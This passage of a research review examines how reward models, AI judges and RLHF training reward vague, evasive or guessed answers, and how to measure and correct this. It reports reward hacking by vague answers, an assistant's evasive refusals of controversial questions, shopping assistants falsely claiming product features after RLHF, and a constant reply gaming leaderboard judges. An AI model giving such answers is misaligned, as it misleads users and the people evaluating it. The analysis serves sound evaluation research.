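Three of the study's authors labelled the vagueness pairs themselves because the research questions required specialist knowledge. For the other four features, they recruited raters online. They report 85.7% agreement on the vagueness pairs, counting a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, which corresponds to unanimous votes on 56 of the 98 pairs with a clear majority. The three labellers knew the purpose of the study and may have recognised the vague versions. Their choices show what experts prefer, and ordinary raters might choose the vague answer more often. If so, the reward models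 would look better calibrated, although the answers they favoured would be no more informative.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are not penalized in preference data because they are hard to prove false. They also found that reward models rely on surface features more than people do. Across five such features, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

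### Retraining reward models to penalise vagueness

The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They used GPT-4o to find pairs in the original training data in which neither answer was vague, and to rewrite the rejected answer to be vaguer. Each new pair trained the reward model to give the answer people had chosen a higher score than the vague one. The researchers used 1,000 of these pairs to correct for vagueness, and ran a separate correction for each of the other features.

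| Correction aimed at | Measure | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Skew | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 |
| Vagueness | Miscalibration | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | Miscalibration | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | Miscalibration | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| List formatting | Miscalibration | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Flattery | Miscalibration | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

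After the vagueness correction, the reward models scored the vague answer higher in about 31% of pairs. This was a large improvement, but the experts chose the vague answer less often.

Retraining barely changed average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The increases for formatting and flattery came from the corrections aimed at those features, not from the vagueness correction, and both intervals include zero. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models had favored structured answers about as much as people did, and flattering ones less.

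Combining the corrections for length, jargon and vagueness, with 500 pairs for each, reduced the vagueness skew to 38.5% and cut miscalibration by 17.9 points. It also lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

The test may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing, using the same instructions. A reward model could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of vague writing, including its headed lists, without becoming any better at recognising vagueness. Testing the corrected model on vague answers from people or from a different language model would show whether this happened. Another useful check would be whether the correction lowers the scores of honest hedges and of broad answers to people who asked for an overview.

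### Hedges in the answers that AI judges prefer

Some preference data for training comes from AI judges. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) examined one such dataset, VLFeedback, in which 12 models answered questions about images and GPT-4V rated the answers. They counted hedges in the preferred and rejected answers, using only pairs whose word counts differed by at most 15%.

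| Wording | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "appears to be" and variants | 381 | 206 | 1.85 |
| "suggesting" and variants | 549 | 321 | 1.71 |
| "could be" | 231 | 193 | 1.20 |
| "might be" | 252 | 220 | 1.15 |
| All hedges | 2,664 | 1,794 | 1.48 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 60.6% | 55.5% | 1.09 |

The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the others. If hedges increased in proportion to length, a 15% difference in length would produce a ratio of at most about 1.18, so length can't account for the gap. The share of answers with any hedge was only slightly higher among the preferred ones, so most of the gap comes from the number of hedges in each answer that contained them.

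The count does not show that GPT-4V preferred the hedges themselves. Some of the 12 models may have both hedged more and written better answers. Some hedges also introduce extra content. "The man is carrying an umbrella, suggesting that rain is likely" has two hedges by this count, but it also makes an inference that a plainer description would lack.

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly by altering 96 answers from a small model. They used fixed rules to change "there is" to "there appears to be", add an opening phrase about the visual information in the image, and append a sentence of filler. None of the changes added a claim about what the image showed. For example, "No one is sitting on the bench. It is empty." grew from 10 words to 34. Three more recent judges scored both versions of each answer.

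| Judge | Score, original | Score, altered | Flagged as hallucinated, original | Flagged as hallucinated, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 56.25% | 53.12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 62.50% | 61.46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 63.54% | 60.42% |

All three judges gave the altered answers significantly higher scores, by about 8%. The changes in the last two columns are much less certain, because they amount to between one and three answers out of 96. The experiment shows that 2026 judges still give padded answers higher scores, but not how much of the increase is due to the hedges, the opening phrase, the filler or the extra length.

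Some of the increase may be deserved, because the judges labeled more than half of the original answers as hallucinations, and "there appears to be a dog" is a smaller mistake than "there is a dog" when the picture contains no dog. A better test would add only the hedge and measure its effect separately on correct and incorrect answers. If a judge rewards honest uncertainty, the hedge should raise scores mainly for incorrect answers, but if it rewards cautious wording regardless of accuracy, scores should rise for both.

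### Do AI judges share experts' standards?

A judge and an expert might differ on more than vagueness. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI judges agree with experts on the general quality of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5.

At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When they were highly confident in their revised judgements, they agreed 68% of the time. The final benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time.

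Frontier models agreed with the labels between about 41% and 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Each model's result is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was only narrowly above chance, and the ranking of the others means little. Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at the maximum setting.

Baig and colleagues identified two sources of error. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question improved models' scores by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which would imply that it got only about four of these 18 right.

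A judge that overvalues a close fit with the question could well favour contentless answers, which often do little more than repeat the question's terms. But *TASTE* can't confirm this, because its researchers scored proposals for overall quality, not vagueness. Their disagreements were often about whether a technique would work or how important a problem was. Someone could label the same proposals for specificity and check whether the judges' errors mostly favour the vaguer proposal in each pair, though 92 pairs may be too few to show it.

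The low scores may also partly reflect how little time everyone had. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. Judging research proposals also differs from spotting empty answers, so a team that wants a judge to find contentless answers has to test it on such answers.

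### Why length and style corrections miss vagueness

Developers of automatic leaderboards have known for years that AI judges favour long answers and elaborate formatting. A common remedy is to fit a statistical model to the judge's choices, with separate terms for the features that should not matter:

ln(odds that A beats B) = quality gap + b × length gap + c × formatting gap

The fitted values of b and c show how strongly length and formatting affect the judge. The leaderboard then sets both gaps to zero and reports the win rate that would remain if the answers had been equally long and similarly formatted.

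If the two answers have the same length and layout, both gaps are zero and the correction changes nothing. Suppose a judge prefers vague answers to specific ones of equal length 61% of the time, a log-odds of 0.45. The formula has no term for vagueness, so it attributes all 0.45 to the "quality gap", and the corrected win rate is still 61%.

When vague answers are shorter, a length correction can make them look better. Suppose the same judge adds 0.005 to the log-odds for every extra word, and the vague answers are 60 words shorter. Their log-odds fall by 0.30, which lowers their raw win rate to 54%. The correction adds the 0.30 back, so the reported win rate is again 61%. It does this even if the answers are short because they leave out the explanation.

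*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case of this, in which a constant reply that ignored the question reached the top of several automatic leaderboards. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 76.9%, rising to 86.5% after controlling for length, an increase Zheng and colleagues attribute to the reply's shortness. The reply was designed to fool the judge, so it is poor evidence of how judges treat ordinary contentless answers. Simpler constant replies, such as praise for the reply's own accuracy, won less than 1% of the time.

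A leaderboard should measure informativeness separately and count it towards the result, rather than add a vagueness term to the formula that adjusts for length and formatting. With that term, the result would show which model is better when both are equally specific, so a model that was usually vague would no longer be penalized for it. Adjusting for length and formatting makes sense because users seldom want either for its own sake, but they do want informative answers.

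Style corrections are still useful in a test for vagueness when a team can't rewrite its pairs to share a layout. The team can include a formatting term and see how much of the skew remains. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, such a term could have shown how much of the 61% was due to lists.

### Adding control pairs

A low skew rate can be misleading if the grader marks down any cautious or general answer. A team can check for this by adding pairs in which the more cautious or general answer is better. All answers except abstentions should be similar in length and layout.

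| Pair | Better answer | What the other choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Informative or contentless | Informative | Tolerance of empty answers |
| Correct or specific but wrong | Correct | A preference for any detail, true or false |
| Honest hedge or unjustified certainty, on a disputed point | Honest hedge | A penalty for all hedging |
| "I don't know" or contentless | "I don't know" | A penalty for abstaining |
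| Broad or narrow, when the asker wants an overview | Broad | A preference for detail regardless of the request |

An AI judge should be given every pair in both orders because it reads the two answers together, but a reward model doesn't need this because it scores each answer separately. A judge may also declare a tie, which the skew formula would count the same as a preference for the specific answer. Ties should have their own column, because a judge that rates an informative answer and a contentless one equally good has failed the test.

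If a judge prefers contentless answers, the team can have it grade each answer with the codebook in a new session. If it gives a contentless answer 0 for content, it has detected the fault but didn't penalise it in the comparison, and a clearer grading prompt may fix that. If it gives the answer a 2, it has missed the fault, much as GPT-5 missed most of the texts that Shaib and colleagues' editors called slop. The team can then add a reference answer to the prompt, so that the judge can check what the contentless answer leaves out.

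## When training rewards a vague answer and when it rewards a guess

Reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring answers more common, so a grader that tolerates vague answers produces a vague model only if those answers score better than the alternatives. When a model can't reliably recall a fact, its answer can be a guess, a vague statement or "I don't know." Which of these scores best depends largely on how often graders notice errors.

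### A small model of the incentive

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that graders give 1 point to an answer that passes as right, −1 to one in which they find an error, 0.4 to a vague answer and 0 to "I don't know". Let p be the probability that the model's specific answer is right, and d the share of wrong answers that graders catch. A wrong answer that slips through also earns 1 point. A specific answer therefore earns 1 unless it is both wrong and caught, which has a probability of d(1 − p) and costs 2 points:

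expected reward = 1 − 2d(1 − p)

The vague answer does better when 0.4 is more than this, which rearranges to

p < 1 − 0.3/d

If graders catch 90% of errors, a vague answer scores higher on average whenever the specific answer has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. If they catch 20%, that threshold falls to −0.5, so guessing always scores higher. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong then earns 0.6 on average. Guessing is always the better choice when the detection rate is below 30%.

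| Chance that the specific answer is right | Reward if graders catch 90% of errors | If they catch 50% | If they catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 67% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 30% | −0.26 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| *Vagueness (0.4) pays better below* | *67%* | *40%* | *Never* |

Better fact-checking makes vague answers more attractive unless graders also score them lower. "I don't know" is never the best choice here, because a vague answer always earns more.

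Training can shift a language model towards the kinds of answers that score highest without the model reasoning about the scoring. When a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted, researchers call it reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists two relevant forms: copying the style of good answers "without producing substantive content", and excessive caution.

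### Evasive replies to harmful requests

The clearest case of people rewarding evasion comes from an early Anthropic chat assistant, trained on the choices of crowdworkers who picked the more helpful reply in some conversations and the less harmful one in others. The assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

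The incentive model predicts that training will favor evasion over a direct answer when someone asks for help with a crime. Raters will object to almost any direct answer, so the chance of approval is low, and they will hardly ever miss the problem, so the detection rate is high.

Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead of evading. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own replies according to a short list of written principles, and trained it on the rewritten replies. They then trained it further on harmlessness, using an AI's choices between replies rather than people's. They also added a sentence to the instructions for the crowdworkers who compared the finished models, telling them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. They report that this instruction narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between two older models,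 one trained only to be helpful and one trained to be harmless as well, apparently because it lowered the reward for evasion.

The finding is old, and it is more about dangerous questions than about questions the model doesn't know the answer to. "Evasive" also seems to cover plain refusals, which are abstentions under the codebook. The finding shows that raters can teach a model to avoid a question, but it doesn't show that they do so when the question is harmless and the model doesn't know the answer.

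### Graders who reward a confident guess

Critics usually complain that graders reward bluffing on ordinary questions. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters prefer polished, comprehensive answers and mark down those that admit uncertainty, so RLHF teaches models to sound as if they know the answer. The paper is a conceptual argument with no new data on raters, but Hosking and colleagues found that annotators preferred assertive answers.

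DeVilling's opening example illustrates vagueness at least as well as bluffing. A model with no access to shipping records tells a customer that, based on typical shipping times, a package should arrive within three to five business days. DeVilling calls this reply a fabrication, but it would apply to almost any package and openly relies on typical times. A rater who likes this answer rewards something close to a contentless one.

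In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, abstaining is never its best option on such a test, because abstaining always scores 0 and some guess has a chance of scoring 1. A vague answer such as "Sometime in autumn" also scores 0, so a bluff must be specific to have a chance of scoring, such as "September 30". In one of their trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if it was known.

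Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and the researchers expect "I don't know" to be rated this way. A "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets a higher score, 5 or 6.

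That rubric can also reward vague answers. A score of 5 or 6 also covers replies that are "missing key information". A judge could give the interplay answer that score, the same as a hallucination and higher than an honest abstention, or could decide that it doesn't help and give it a 3. Tests with an answer key don't allow that discretion, and should push models towards guessing.

### Shopping assistants trained to please customers

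Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured empty wording and false claims in the same models, before and after RLHF. Their title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They looked for four kinds:

| Kind | Definition | Increase after RLHF, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, superficially persuasive text with no substance | 39.8 |
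| Weasel words | Ambiguous phrases, such as "many experts say", that avoid a firm statement | 26.8 |
| Paltering | True statements selected to mislead | 57.8 |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6 |

The increases come from a simulated shop with 1,200 scenarios. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks the assistant which has a certain feature. The assistant can see a table of the products' features, but the customer can't. In one scenario, a customer needs a television with an OLED screen. Before RLHF, the assistant replied that two of the sets had no panel type listed and the third had an ordinary LED panel. Afterwards, it said that the first two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which doesn't tell the customer whether either has an OLED screen.

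The labels are shaky. OpenAI's o3-mini applied them, and Liang and colleagues checked it by having ten people judge each of 30 replies for each kind of bullshit. The people agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18 for empty rhetoric and 0.03 for weasel words, where 0 is chance agreement. o3-mini matched the majority on 70% of the replies for empty rhetoric and 83% for weasel words. It always matched when at least 80% of the people agreed, but these were the easy cases. In a second study, people who had first read o3-mini's reasoning accepted its verdicts at least 89% of the time, though the researchers concede that the reasoning probably swayed them.

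The judge's instructions also list "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words, so the judge may count an honest hedge as weasel words, even when an assistant doesn't know whether a television has a feature and rightly says that it might. One reply can also fall into several of the judge's categories. A rise in empty rhetoric therefore doesn't necessarily mean a rise in contentless answers, since a reply can praise a product extravagantly and still state exactly which features it has.

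The evidence on guessing is much firmer because the researchers controlled what information the assistant received. The table gives the share of replies in which one of the models, Llama 3 8b, claimed the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant had been told | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
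| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the assistant had no information, it said so or expressed uncertainty 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards. It had not lost track of what it knew. The researchers also asked the model directly whether it believed that a product had a feature, and compared these beliefs with what it told customers:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims|

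The index is 0 when a model's claims match its beliefs exactly (or reverse them exactly, as a consistent liar's would) and 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. It covers only definite claims, so it misses answers that make none.

The feedback in this "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came from a language model, not people. The trained models were taken from *RLHS*, an earlier paper by the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70b, to simulate customers. Each simulated customer chatted with two assistants, chose what to buy and indicated which service it preferred. The results therefore show what happens when a model is trained on simulated customers' preferences, and real shoppers might have rewarded different answers.

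These customers also gave their feedback before finding out whether the product met their needs, and they couldn't see the feature table. They had almost no way to catch a false claim, so d was close to 0, where guessing always wins under the incentive model. *RLHS* also tested a higher d by simulating the outcome of each purchase and showing it to the customer before asking for a preference. Models trained on this later feedback were more truthful. When a customer wanted an 8K television and none was available, the model trained on immediate feedback named two sets that supposedly qualified, while the model trained on later feedback answered that there were none.

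Feedback after the purchase could also discourage vagueness. *RLHS* gives a score of −1 if the customer buys something unsuitable, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 if they buy a suitable product, with the cheapest suitable product earning the full point. If a customer learns nothing and leaves, the score is 0, so a vague answer would no longer earn extra reward for sounding helpful. Counting contentless answers from models trained with and without feedback after the purchase would test this.

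### Did the empty wording do any harm?

Liang and colleagues used the same outcome scoring to estimate how much each kind of bullshit harmed the customer, holding the other three constant.

| Kind | Change in outcome score, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |

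Neither figure for empty rhetoric was significant at the researchers' 1% level. Weasel words did a little harm before RLHF and no detectable harm afterwards. Misleading true statements became the most harmful kind, and their harm was nearly as large as the gap between a perfect purchase and no purchase.

The result suggests that a developer who can fix only one of these faults in a shopping assistant should start with the misleading claims. It doesn't show that contentless answers are harmless, because the analysis compares replies that contain flowery language with replies that don't, and many of the flowery ones may also have answered the question. A truly contentless reply leaves the customer to buy without the information they needed or buy nothing, when an informative one could have led to a score of 1.

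The same RLHF training had smaller effects on other tests. Across 100 other assistant roles, empty rhetoric rose by 9.4 points and weasel words by 9.9. On political questions, they rose by 6.1 and 9.8 points. The researchers also tested five commercial and open models on politics without any extra training. Weasel words were the most common kind of bullshit, appearing in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies to political opinion questions and 83% of GPT-4o-mini's. This fits the incentive model, since a definite opinion is bound to displease someone, but developers may also want their models to be reticent about politics.

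### Rewarding "I don't know"

One remedy is to score abstention higher than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence target t in the test instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%.

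Stating a penalty for wrong answers is not enough to make a model abstain if it was trained without one. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and warned them of penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into training, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, answering beats abstaining on average when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is Kalai's rule rearranged. They trained a small model, Qwen3 1.7b, on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1, fewer than 2% were wrong,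 and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

The trade-off was less favourable for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. They kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, r. A specific answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so a model should abstain when p is below (1 + r)/2.

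| Reward for abstaining | Should abstain below | Granite 2b: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4b: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The simple theory fits these results well. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model has no reason to abstain when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, and neither model did. Granite got about 47% right without the option to abstain. If it could barely separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, it should have abstained on nearly everything once the threshold passed 47%, and it roughly did. Qwen separated them better. With the highest reward for abstaining, it was right on 82% of the questions it answered,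 compared with 67.5% before training. Each test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

The method failed on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues got Granite to abstain by first training it on examples in which "I don't know" had replaced 30% of the correct answers. Models already pad their answers when they are unsure, so a reward that favored vague answers would have some to reinforce from the start.

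### Why a three-way reward can leave room for vagueness

In both studies, a program could check every answer, because the model had to give an option letter, a mathematical result or the solution to a puzzle. A vague answer in that format is wrong. An explanation of why a bridge fell has no such format. A grader whose only three categories are right, wrong and abstention has to mark the interplay answer right, because it contains no error and doesn't admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are incomplete and that a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging or leaving out details.

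Suppose graders catch every factual error and mark 40% of vague answers right. In one version of the example, they count the other 60% as abstentions. In the other version, they mark 10% wrong and count 50% as abstentions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Vague answers marked wrong | Average reward for vagueness | Specific answer pays best above | Best choice below that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4 | 70% | Vague answer |
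| 9 | 0% | 0.4 | 94% | Vague answer |
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 | 65% | Vague answer |
| 9 | 10% | −0.5 | 90% | "I don't know" |

If graders never mark vague answers wrong, raising the penalty for wrong answers only makes the model give vague answers more often, and it never abstains. A high penalty leads to honest abstention only if graders also penalize vague answers to some extent.

Rewarding a model for accurately stating its confidence can also favor vague answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to give a numerical confidence with each answer, and combines a point for correctness with a Brier score for the confidence. If the reward is the point minus the squared error of the stated confidence, a model that accurately reports its probability p of being right receives p² on average. A vague answer that graders accept 90% of the time therefore averages 0.81, while a specific answer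 with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to write longer answers. An answer earned 1 point if an AI judge could verify every claim and 0 if even one failed. They report that the models commonly learned an "evasive strategy" of giving answers that were too brief or uninformative. The table shows one of the models, Qwen3 4b, before and after training. The last column is the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were true.

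| Test | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 47% → 79% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| General questions (LongFact) | 38% → 73% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Biographies | 5% → 44% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

The biographies improved because the model made fewer false claims and more true ones. On the other two tests, it dropped many true claims along with false ones. The answers still averaged several facts each, so most were not contentless, but the training clearly favored answers with less content.

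The scoring rule explains why. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with 14 claims is entirely correct 49% of the time, while one with four claims is entirely correct 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues subtracted up to 0.2 points for low information density, but an answer with four claims still earns 0.61 on average after the full deduction, compared with 0.49 for one with 14 claims and no deduction. Their evaluation counts an answer with no checkable claims as correct, and if the reward does the same, that answer earns 0.8 even after the full deduction.

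### Rewarding detail

Wang and colleagues tried two stronger incentives. In the first, an AI judge compared each answer with the original model's and gave a point if the new one was more informative, regardless of accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims. The researchers think the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The second incentive rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer without checking them, which again encouraged guessing. It produced more claims, but accuracy was the lowest of the three methods on all three tests.

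*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) pays only for claims that a search supports:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and λ and μ are weights. *Only Say What You Know* describes the last two terms as a guard against answers that are too short. The logarithm makes the first few supported claims worth the most. Going from zero to one adds 0.69λ, while going from 20 to 21 adds 0.05λ.

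The first term also gives an answer with no checkable claims 0/1, or 0, whereas a rule that every claim must be true would give it full marks. Such an answer can then earn points only if the judge prefers it, but reward models and AI judges often fail to mark vague answers down. Trivial facts also count towards F, so a model could still earn points by stating the obvious.

A more direct remedy is to grade contentless answers as a fourth category, with a lower score than "I don't know". In the incentive model from the start of this section, suppose graders give a contentless answer −1 when they recognise it and 0.4 when they don't. Abstaining then scores better than a vague answer if graders recognise more than 29% of contentless answers. GPT-5 flagged only 12% of the texts that Shaib and colleagues' editors called slop. Slop is a broader category, but if graders recognised contentless answers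 at that rate, a vague answer would still score 0.23 on average.

How well graders catch errors determines what replaces the vague answers. If they catch 90% of errors, a model that can no longer gain from vagueness should guess when its chance of being right is above 44% and abstain otherwise. If they catch only half, a guess earns p points on average, where p is the chance of being right. This is never less than the 0 points for abstaining, so the model would replace its vague answers with guesses. Before changing the reward to penalise vagueness, a developer should therefore measure how many planted errors the graders catch.

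## Combining the measures and reporting a rate

A developer who changes a model's training to discourage vagueness needs to know how often the model gives contentless answers before and after the change. Estimating that rate takes a sample, expert labels, a detector and a correction for the detector's mistakes. The audit below uses invented numbers.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

A team draws 3,000 of its model's answers to questions that ask for an explanation, with 300 for each combination of five topics and two levels of difficulty. It sets aside 300 replies that openly abstain, ask a necessary clarifying question or correct a false premise, which leaves 2,700.

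The overall rate will apply only to the sample's mix of questions. If the model gives contentless answers to 6% of easy questions and 22% of hard ones, the average is 14% when half the sample is hard, but only about 9% for users who ask hard questions a fifth of the time. The team should report the rates for easy and hard questions separately, or weight them by how often users ask each kind.

Experts then apply the codebook to 700 answers picked at random from the 2,700. They find 100 contentless answers and 600 sound ones. An answer counts as sound if it has some content, right or wrong. A random sample will include some of the contentless answers that the detector misses, so the team can count them.

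The team splits the labelled answers into two halves, each with 50 contentless answers and 300 sound ones. It uses the first half to set up the detector and the second to test it.

### A cheap screen and a costly second check

The team first screens answers with the test that matches answers to questions, which costs little to run. If an answer fails, an AI judge compares it with a reference answer. The team uses the judge only on these answers because having an expert write the references is expensive. The detector flags an answer if it fails both checks.

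The team picks a cut-off at which the screen catches 47 of the 50 contentless answers in the first half. The same cut-off catches 45 in the second half. A small drop is normal, since the team chose the cut-off to suit the first half.

| Second half | Contentless answers | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by experts | 50 | 300 |
| Fail the screen | 45 | 90 |
| Also fail the second check | 40 | 24 |
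| Detector's success rate | 80% caught | 92% passed |

The judge had to read only 135 of the 350 answers. If the team adjusts the cut-off to improve these results, it will need new labelled answers to retest the detector.

The judge's prompt should separate emptiness from error. A prompt in *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) does this, using a question about the year an English chemist died. An answer that names the chemist, William Crookes, but gives no year counts as evasive, while one that gives the wrong year does not. The prompt also counts partial information as evasive. An answer that scores 1 in the codebook is not contentless, so a team using the codebook would have to narrow the prompt.

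### Why several weak flags beat one

The screen could also combine several flags, as survey researchers do, because each check for careless responding catches a particular kind of carelessness. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* gives the example of someone who picks the same option all the way down the page. A search for long runs of the same answer catches this person, but a consistency check does not, because identical answers are consistent.

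Curran (2016), in *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*, recommends using the checks in series, as "multiple hurdles", with each removing the cases it detects best. Strict cut-offs limit the false alarms that accumulate across checks. Suppose three flags each catch 35% of contentless answers and wrongly flag 2% of sound ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will flag 73% of the contentless answers and 6% of the sound ones.

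In Goldammer and colleagues' first experiment, all the working indices together caught 69% of partly careless people at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 53% for the best single index. At a 1% false alarm rate, the figures were 46% and 14%. The advantage was less clear in another of their experiments, where the full set caught 61% and eight plain instructions such as "select disagree" caught 54%, a gap that could be due to chance. They seem to have fitted the combined scores to the same people they were classifying, so the combined scores would probably do somewhat worse on new respondents.

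As Curran points out, two checks may be positively correlated, negatively correlated or unrelated. If an answer has a 14% chance of being contentless, one of the flags above raises that chance to 74%, and a second, independent flag raises it to 98%. But if both flags respond to the same thing, such as common words, the second adds no information and the chance stays at 74%. Someone who treats the flags as independent will then be far too confident, and will wrongly judge plain answers like "the deck twisted in the wind until it broke" to be contentless.

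To find overlapping flags, the team should check how the flags correlate among the sound answers and, separately, among the contentless ones, because any two flags that work will correlate across the whole sample, as both respond to contentless answers. The team can keep one flag from each overlapping group, or fit a logistic regression to the first half of the labels, which gives overlapping flags less weight. *Accounting for careless and insufficient effort responding in large-scale survey data* notes a lack of guidelines for setting up multiple hurdles, so the team has to set the cut-offs from labelled answers too.

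### Correcting the flagged rate

The team runs the finished detector on the 2,000 answers without labels, and it flags 360 of them, or 18%. Some of those are false alarms, and the detector has missed some contentless answers:

flagged rate = true positive rate × true rate + (1 − true negative rate) × (1 − true rate)

The true positive rate is the share of contentless answers that the detector catches, and the true negative rate is the share of sound answers that it passes. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

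true rate = (flagged rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

For the audit, this is (0.18 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.92 − 1), or 0.10 / 0.72, which is about 14%, or about 278 of the 2,000 answers. The detector caught 222 of these contentless answers, missed 56 and wrongly flagged 138 others, so only about 62% of the flagged answers are contentless. The team shouldn't publish a flagged answer as an example of the fault until a person has read it.

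Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to AI judges and give an interval that allows for uncertainty in the detector's error rates as well as in the flagged rate. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

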